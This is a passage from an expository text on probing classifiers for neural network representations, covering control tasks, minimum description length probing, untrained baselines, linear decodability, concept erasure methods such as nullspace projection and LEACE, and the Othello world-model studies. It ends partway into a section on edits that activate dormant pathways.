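Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from grammar. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

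The table shows results for ELMo, the recurrent language model from the previous section. There are 45 tags, and the figures are percentages.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
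| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and the larger probe's is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The extra capacity adds 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and more than 21 on random ones, so it mostly helps the probe memorise. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dropout, the usual method of restraining a probe, did not reliably help, whereas cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

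Probes on layer 1 have slightly higher accuracy, but probes on layer 2 have higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily and use its usual part of speech as a shortcut. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. A look-up table with no learned parameters solves the task for every word in the training data. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words.

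Hewitt and Liang also interpret the larger probe's errors differently from Pimentel and colleagues. The probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had not. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the final "s" with the signs of a proper noun, producing a distinction that is not in ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. Both points seem fair, because they serve different aims. A parser should make as few errors as possible, but someone studying ELMo needs to know whether the distinction came from ELMo or the probe.

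Random labels also don't isolate the probe's contribution as cleanly as the definition of selectivity suggests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. It reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't help with a random task. It can help, because a random tag depends on the word's identity, which hidden states encode.

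High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorising a label for each word, but it does not rule out any other shortcut, so the control has to test for the shortcut that the data allow. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and they go too far in treating a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

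*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and position can't explain those margins.

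### The cost of learning a label

Accuracy at the end of training doesn't measure how much data the probe needed to get there. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this by measuring how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver, when both have the hidden states but only the sender has the labels. The better the states predict the labels, the shorter the message.

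In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. There are $K$ possible labels, and the first block, up to example $t_1$, goes out without any compression at $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both parties then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

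$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

For example, the labels "singular" and "plural" for eight nouns could be sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels take 2 bits. If a probe trained on those two nouns gives the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8 each, they take $2 \times 0.32 = 0.64$ bits. If the probe is then retrained on all four nouns and gives the last four correct labels 0.95 each, they take $4 \times 0.07 = 0.30$ bits. The total is 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits without compression. If another layer's probe gives the correct labels only 0.5 each in the second block and 0.7 each in the third, the total is 6.1 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all eight nouns, but the first layer's code is less than half as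 long.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags needed a much longer code. Accuracy also changed with the set-up. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, while ranking by code length consistently put layer 1 first. Voita and Titov got similar results from a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself.

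Selectivity favours layer 2 and description length favours layer 1, for the same model and the same property. These results are compatible because the two measures capture different things. The tags are easier to learn from layer 1, while a probe can memorise words less easily from layer 2. Which layer encodes parts of speech best therefore depends on the measure, and the same applies to layer profiles like those for BERT.

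A code length also depends on the dataset, the labels and the kind of probe, so the 96,000 bits for layer 1 mean little unless compared with another figure for the same data.

### What an untrained network already provides

A different control keeps the real labels and changes the network. Clark and colleagues applied it to attention maps, using a randomly initialised BERT. For hidden states, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomised all the weights above them. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then code length in thousands of bits.

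| Task | Word vectors | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3; 462 | 95.7; 294 | 97.8; 192 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9; 175 | 90.3; 106 | 94.0; 74 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9; 1,149 | 77.6; 1,081 | 86.4; 570 |
| Coreference | 89.9; 60 | 90.7; 65 | 92.9; 51 |

For parts of speech and grammatical relations, the untrained layer provides about 70 per cent of the trained layer's gain in accuracy over word vectors. It mixes information from neighbouring words at random, which is evidently enough for a probe to use much of the context. A score of 94.0 for grammatical relations would therefore exaggerate what the layer learned in training. For types of phrase, the untrained layer provides only 16 per cent of the gain, so far more of it comes from training.

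Researchers need this comparison with a random layer to explain what a model has learned, but not to find out what information a layer makes available, because later layers can still use information that a random layer preserves.

### Properties that come from the data

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* examines whether a model encodes a property because its task requires it. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the control, the researchers kept only the training pairs with both sentences in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Tense never varies in these data, so it can't help a model tell a correct inference from a wrong one. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense using new sentences in the past and present.

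For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe scored 82.9 per cent on the ordinary model and 82.8 on the past-tense model, compared with 50 for guessing. For the number of the subject, the scores were 79.5 and 78.8. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the words that reveal the property did not appear in both the training and test sentences.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. On the full training data, replacing these with random vectors cut the score for tense from 82.5 to 61.4. Even then, the models encoded tense above chance, and about equally well whether or not they had a use for it. The automatic tense labels agreed with existing ones only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the control data, which might account for a little of the similarity.

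The word vectors are perhaps most relevant to current language models, which acquire everything in one long pretraining run. A probe on a model adapted to a narrow task may mostly detect information left over from pretraining. In the synthetic experiment, networks with smaller hidden states encoded less of the random noise while still solving their task, so spare capacity seems to be one reason models retain information they do not need.

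Word meanings can also help a syntax probe. In "The dog chased the ball", anyone who knows that dogs chase balls can guess how the words relate without parsing the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed many such cues by replacing words with invented ones of the same grammatical type. The example might become "The florp drusked the blem", which has the same parse tree. They trained two kinds of probe on normal English and tested them on the altered sentences.

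The first probe was the structural probe from the previous section, scored by the correlation between true and predicted distances in the tree. On normal sentences, BERT scored 0.078 higher than a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. On nonsense sentences, this lead shrank by 53 per cent to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77 per cent, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 achieved by linking neighbouring words. The second probe learned to recover the tree's links directly. Its scores dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, but with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

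Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's result shows that the earlier scores mixed syntax with meaning. Hewitt and Manning's figure of 82.5 per cent of links applies to BERT on newspaper sentences, where syntax and meaning usually agree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences may have learned to rely on meaning even if BERT also encodes syntax separately. The fair test would train the probe on nonsense too, but they had too few invented words for that. These words were also absent from the language models' training data, so the models' hidden states may have been unusual in other ways.

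### Linear decoding from random features

Researchers usually make probes linear so that they detect a property in the hidden states instead of computing it themselves. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that this safeguard weakens as hidden states get wider. It builds on the known result that a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function. Random features are fixed random functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies.

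Suppose the input has $k$ underlying factors, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, some linear probe recovers all of them with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ once the number of random features reaches

$$d = \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\, \delta}$$

Here $K$ limits the size of each feature and $R$ measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features. The formula doesn't involve training, so with enough features, successful linear decoding doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the factors.

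Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics for distinguishing two kinds of representation, since a probe can succeed on both. In a "linear world model", the hidden state is almost entirely a linear function of the factors being probed. In a "kernel machine", the factors are still linearly decodable, but most of the variance in the hidden state is unrelated to them.

**Reverse predictivity.** A reverse probe predicts the hidden state from the factors, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the factors from the hidden state. The reverse probe's $R^2$ is the share of the state's total variance that a linear function of the factors explains. If a state has ten uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and two of them are the two factors, the ordinary probe's $R^2$ is 1 because it can read those two coordinates directly, but the reverse probe's $R^2$ is $2/10 = 0.2$.

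**Spectral concentration** measures whether the factors account for the directions in which the hidden states vary most. For two factors, we take the two directions of greatest variance, rescale them to equal variance and calculate how much of each is a linear function of the factors.

**Generalisation.** Researchers train the probe under one condition and test it under another, for example on pictures in a different style.

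They first tried these on a simulation with two known factors, each a number between −1 and 1. The factors passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small neural network with 1,024 output features. They trained some networks to make the factors linearly readable and left others random. Some of the trained networks also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

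| Network with 1,024 features | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

A linear probe would score essentially perfectly on all three. The random network reached a forward $R^2$ near 1 with only about 100 features. Its states form a curved sheet when plotted, while those of the network with weight decay lie on a flat plane.

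The other diagnostics were less able to distinguish the trained networks from the random one at this width. The random network scored 0.71 for spectral concentration and 0.89 for extrapolation to numbers outside the probe's training range, compared with about 1 for the trained networks. So a probe may extrapolate well even on a random network, if the network is wide enough.

To test real networks, the researchers generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and probed DINOv3, an image transformer trained without labels, for the twelve coordinates of the figures' positions. The forward $R^2$ was 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33 or 0.66, depending on how the researchers set the penalty on the probe's weights. At 768 features, random weights did not make the factors fully decodable, so forward decoding still gave some evidence of learning. The theoretical result is a warning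 about very wide networks and simple factors, and each case needs its own untrained baseline.

The reverse $R^2$ was only 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Twelve factors can't account for all the variance in a state that varies in hundreds of directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues derive a ceiling. With $r$ independent factors, the reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of variance in the top $r$ directions. In one drawing style, DINOv3 reached 35 per cent of the ceiling and its untrained copy reached 5 per cent. The variance predictable from the positions was also more concentrated in DINOv3, whose top 17 directions held 90 per cent of it, whereas untrained copies needed 55 to 59.

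When the drawing style changed, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The researchers stress that the gap between the models remained, which suggests that DINOv3 learned something about position beyond one style. But the absolute drop is large. Even after they rescaled the probe's output for the new style, the $R^2$ was only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

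Photographs of faces gave similar results, with trained models at 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling. On two sets of simpler images, however, the trained model had a higher forward $R^2$ and a lower reverse $R^2$ than the untrained networks. The untrained networks' variance on these images lay in very few directions, so a small set of factors could easily account for much of it.

A factor's share of variance also doesn't measure its importance. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the forward $R^2$ for positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger model presumably represents more besides position. A low reverse $R^2$ is therefore evidence against the claim that a layer is organised mainly around a factor, but not against the weaker claim that the layer makes the factor easy to extract.

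Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low. For example, if a hidden state consists only of ten digits placed evenly around a circle, as in the previous section, predicting the state from the digit's value gives a reverse $R^2$ of 0.32, although the state encodes nothing else. The ribbons that Kumar and colleagues found for numbers would score low for the same reason. Directions with little variance also score low, even if the model relies on them. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, but they suggest applying the diagnostics to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes.

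### Does the architecture favour linear readouts?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, are more optimistic about linear probes. They observe that transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ of an attention head. The output layer is also linear and computes the model's final scores for the next word from the last hidden state. They argue that any feature that passes through such a map must have the same linear form in every context.

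The proof is short. Suppose that a linear interface reads a feature from the hidden state $h(c)$ in context $c$ as $w \cdot h(c)$. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, the readings must be equal:

$$w \cdot h(c_1) = w \cdot h(c_2)$$

The two states can then differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. For instance, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" may produce very different states, but if both express "France", they must have the same component along the direction from which the interface reads it.

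The theorem covers only "communicable" features, which by definition a linear interface can recover. It shows what follows if a linear interface reads out features such as grammatical number or the location of a city, but it does not prove that a transformer will represent them linearly.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the broader idea that the readout shapes the representation. They trained a two-layer transformer to do modular division, but replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore allows linear structure but does not require it. The finding is most informative about the last layer, where an ordinary model's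 answer has to be linearly readable.

They also derive that the state for the word "France" should point in the direction of the France feature, so it can serve as a probe without labelled examples. They tested this by applying the states of class names as probes to attention-head outputs for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On the best head in Llama 3 8B, the probes identified the right country out of five for 83 per cent of descriptions, and the right emotion out of six for 52 per cent. Choosing the best head inflates these scores. Still, a probe with no fitted weights has far less freedom than one trained on labels, so its success is better evidence that the direction comes from the model rather than from fitting the probe.

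Some parts of a transformer use their input nonlinearly. The attention weights depend on products of queries and keys, and Saurez and colleagues accept that features used there may not follow the theorem. A feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix, so it could compute whether $a$ and $b$ differ, the property in the earlier example, from a layer on which every linear probe fails. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that later layers can't use a property.

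The theorem is compatible with the random-features result because the theorem concerns what a linear interface requires, while the random-features result concerns what a linear probe can find. Together they support a fairly modest reading of a successful linear probe as a global explanation. If a probe can decode grammatical number from a layer, an attention head could copy that information with a linear map, whether it is decodable because of training or just because the layer is wide enough. Whether any head does copy it depends on the head's own matrices, which aren't used to train the probe.

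## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe for grammatical number would be just as accurate even if every later layer ignored number. Researchers therefore test whether a model uses a property by changing the hidden state partway through a run, letting the remaining layers finish, and comparing the new output with the original.

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe reads, researchers may remove the property from the hidden state or change it, for instance from plural to singular. Both require knowing which part of the state carries the property, and most methods rely on a probe to find it. If the probe identifies the wrong part, researchers may draw the wrong conclusion about what the model uses.

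### Removing a property direction by direction

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, originally to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. For a property with two values, the method works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states, and scale its weights to a vector $w$ of length 1.
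2. Subtract from each state its component along $w$, which gives $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed states and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 2.6$ and the new state is $h - 2.6w = (1.44, -1.08)$. The classifier's weighted sum for the new state is $0.6 \times 1.44 - 0.8 \times 1.08 = 0$, and it is also zero for every other state changed in this way. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of states for which this sum is zero. If the property has more than two values, each round removes several directions.

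Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often find the property in another. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the process for 35 rounds on fixed word vectors to remove the difference between words associated with men and with women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may still use the rest.

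### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs particular linguistic properties to predict words. They removed a property from BERT's last layer, passed the changed states to the output layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Any damage to the hidden states might lower accuracy, so one control removed as many random directions as were removed for the property. A second control gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

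In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94 per cent of the time before any directions were removed. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
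| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation across the six properties has a magnitude of about 0.09 ($p$ = 0.87), but with so few properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The performance drops are also hard to compare across properties, as they acknowledge, because the number of removed directions ranges from 22 to 738.

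The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could identify them about 25 percentage points more often than guessing, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. This one case is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer even when the rest of the model doesn't need it.

The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence that the model uses them. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8 per cent, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other property. The evidence is much stronger for the 12 parts of speech, where random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points and targeted removal lowered it by 32.

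BERT was trained to predict masked words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the tests with the target word masked. Removing part-of-speech information now affected some kinds of word much more than others. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. A single figure for how much BERT uses parts of speech would not show these differences. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

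The layers where the property matters also depend on the task. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes could read it with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. When the word was masked, removing it did the most damage at layers 3 and 12. Removing phrase-boundary information had some effect in the middle layers, so BERT may use it before the last layer.

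### Erasing a property with a formula

Removing hundreds of directions to erase a property with 12 or 45 values can also remove unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection makes gender about as hard to decode linearly as 35 rounds of nullspace projection do, while changing the remaining structure less.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest change to the hidden states that stops a linear probe from reading the label. They proved that, for the loss functions normally used to train probes, linear classifiers can't improve on a constant guess exactly when the hidden states have the same average for every label. In the toy layer with four nouns, the singular states average $(2.5, 0.5)$ and the plural states $(-1.5, 0.5)$. Setting every first coordinate to 0.5 makes the averages equal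 without changing the second coordinate.

For states whose coordinates are correlated, the formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state. The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, this removes at most one direction.

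*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still help distinguish two groups when their averages are equal. Suppose all singular nouns score 0 on some weighted sum and three plural nouns score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, but a random plural noun outscores a random singular one two times in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic test for parts of speech in BERT with 18 labels. Nullspace projection removed 360 directions without completely erasing the property, while their formula removed 17. Nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, and the formula had its largest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions, which suggests that the peak at layer 6 reflects general damage.

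The formula also made it practical to erase a property at every layer, so that later layers can't recover it from what remains. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so the apparent importance of part-of-speech information depends heavily on the method used to erase it.

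For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 after the erasure. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should not do worse than that, so even this more careful erasure probably damaged something else.

### When the probe picks up the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

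For example, suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state distinguishes two professions and the second distinguishes women from men. The data contain two women, at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and two men, at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The second coordinate alone is enough to identify everyone's gender, but common training methods favour the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. That distance is 1 for a boundary based on the second coordinate alone and 1.41 for one based on the sum of both coordinates, so a probe trained this way also uses profession.

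Removing the probe's direction moves both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$. A classifier that reads profession from the first coordinate can no longer distinguish these two people, although it never used gender. In amnesic probing, its lower accuracy would wrongly count as evidence that it used gender. The new first coordinate is half the difference between profession and gender, so the classifier's output now depends on gender.

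Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same problem in trained networks. They trained one network to judge whether a sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained negation words such as "never" or all lacked them, so the network had no reason to use negation. Removing negation with nullspace projection nevertheless reduced the network's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. In similar tests on two collections of tweets, the classifiers' accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

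Removing random directions would not reveal this error, because removing directions that correlate with the task usually does more damage. Giving the model the labels for the removed property is a better check, since knowing someone's gender would not fully restore the lost information about their profession.

The erasure formula avoids the mistake in the toy example. It changes only the second coordinate, because women and men both average 0 on the first. But if most of the women had one profession and most of the men the other, the averages would differ on both coordinates, and equalising them would also alter the information about profession. A later method, SPLINCE, tries to prevent this by preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task's labels.

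### A board inside a model of Othello

Rewriting a property is a more specific test than removing it, because researchers can predict what the new output should be. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5", and they gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. The model could not have been relying on memorised games, because this rate was still 0.02 per cent when they removed every game with one of the four possible opening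 moves from the training data and tested the model on games that included it.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 per cent. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

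To test whether the model used this board, they chose one square and adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from a middle layer to the last, since later layers could otherwise restore the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting omitted legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

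The edits worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen these positions in training, so it must be able to work out legal moves from an edited board. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe reads than a drop in accuracy would be, because general damage to the model would not produce the correct moves for a specific new board.

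### How the labels decided what the probe found

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. A linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, higher than the 98.7 per cent the nonlinear probe achieved with the old labels.

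A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. It is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A hidden state that stores the owner and the turn as separate coordinates determines the colour, but a linear probe can't extract it, just as it couldn't extract whether $a$ and $b$ differ in the earlier example. The probe could still recognise empty squares, which made up 53 per cent of squares in Li and colleagues' data, so guessing the colour of every disc would give it about 76 per cent accuracy.

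"Mine" and "yours" also suit the game better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. People see black and white discs, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

Adding a single vector to the hidden state at each layer, for example in the "mine" direction, was enough to edit the board. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

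The earlier edits, which used black and white as labels, had also worked. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner, so a successful edit could not show whether colour or ownership was the more natural description for the model. The two descriptions make different global claims about how the layer encodes the board, and distinguishing them required new labels. A probe tests only the properties that researchers think to label. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour, which probing only for the current board would not have revealed.

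The board representation does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board representation at this stage still reduces errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may find legal moves both by a shortcut and by a slower route that uses the board.

### Refitting the probe after removal

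Instead of amnesic probing, many studies remove only the single direction that a probe uses. If the model's accuracy drops, they conclude that the model needed the property the probe detects, and otherwise they conclude that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained a new probe on the changed states to test whether removing the direction had removed the property at all.

Removing what a probe reads does not necessarily prevent a new probe from recovering the same information. In one small network that tracks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the removal, and a new probe's was 0.988 afterwards, on a scale where guessing scores 0. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

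Jiang explains the result with a hidden state that stores the same value in both of its coordinates, $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe reads only the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. If the rest of the model reads the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though the hidden state still contains $y$. If it reads the second, its accuracy stays the same even though the model depends on $y$. So neither a large drop in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the property.

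The problem is which directions are removed as well as how many. The erasure formula would remove the direction $(1, 1)$, which takes $(y, y)$ to $(0, 0)$ in one step.

Jiang instead used nullspace projection to remove the whole subspace that linear probes could read, and removed random subspaces of the same size as a control. The tests included two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned on the tasks: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which updates a running state instead of using attention. The loss in the table is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared after the removal.

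| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | New probe after removal | Loss, probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Pythia | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On the odd-or-even task, removing a single direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate lowered accuracy by 3.6 per cent for Pythia and 0.02 per cent for Mamba. Someone relying on that test would have concluded that the models hardly used the property.

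The removal was incomplete, since probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before reaching the limit of 256 directions. The loss of 0.71 also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. For bracket depth in Pythia, removing random directions did so much damage that the comparison is much weaker.

I think these experiments show more about the shortcut than about the models. The property Jiang removed was the answer to the task, and on the odd-or-even task Jiang removed it in the last few layers. Removing the answer just before the output should make a model fail. Removing an intermediate result that the model is not trained to report would be more informative.

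### Where a property is readable and where removal hurts

Jiang also compared the layers where probes are most accurate with those where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. On the bracket task, they differed in all three pretrained models:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there (%) | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
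| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

On the odd-or-even task, the two layers were the same for Pythia-160M, and no layer of Mamba showed a clear effect. These losses come from removing one direction, so they measure how sensitive the model is to a change in that direction, not where the model depends on the property. Removing a whole subspace at every layer would be a better test, but Jiang did not run it because the limit on how many directions could be removed was usually too low to erase the property even at one layer.

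Probes find part-of-speech information mainly in BERT's early layers, but erasing that information does the most damage near the last layers when the word is visible in the input. Researchers therefore need an experiment separate from probing to find out where a model relies on a property.

### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can be misleading even if it produces the predicted output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can activate a normally dormant pathway and so make a model behave as if a property had changed.

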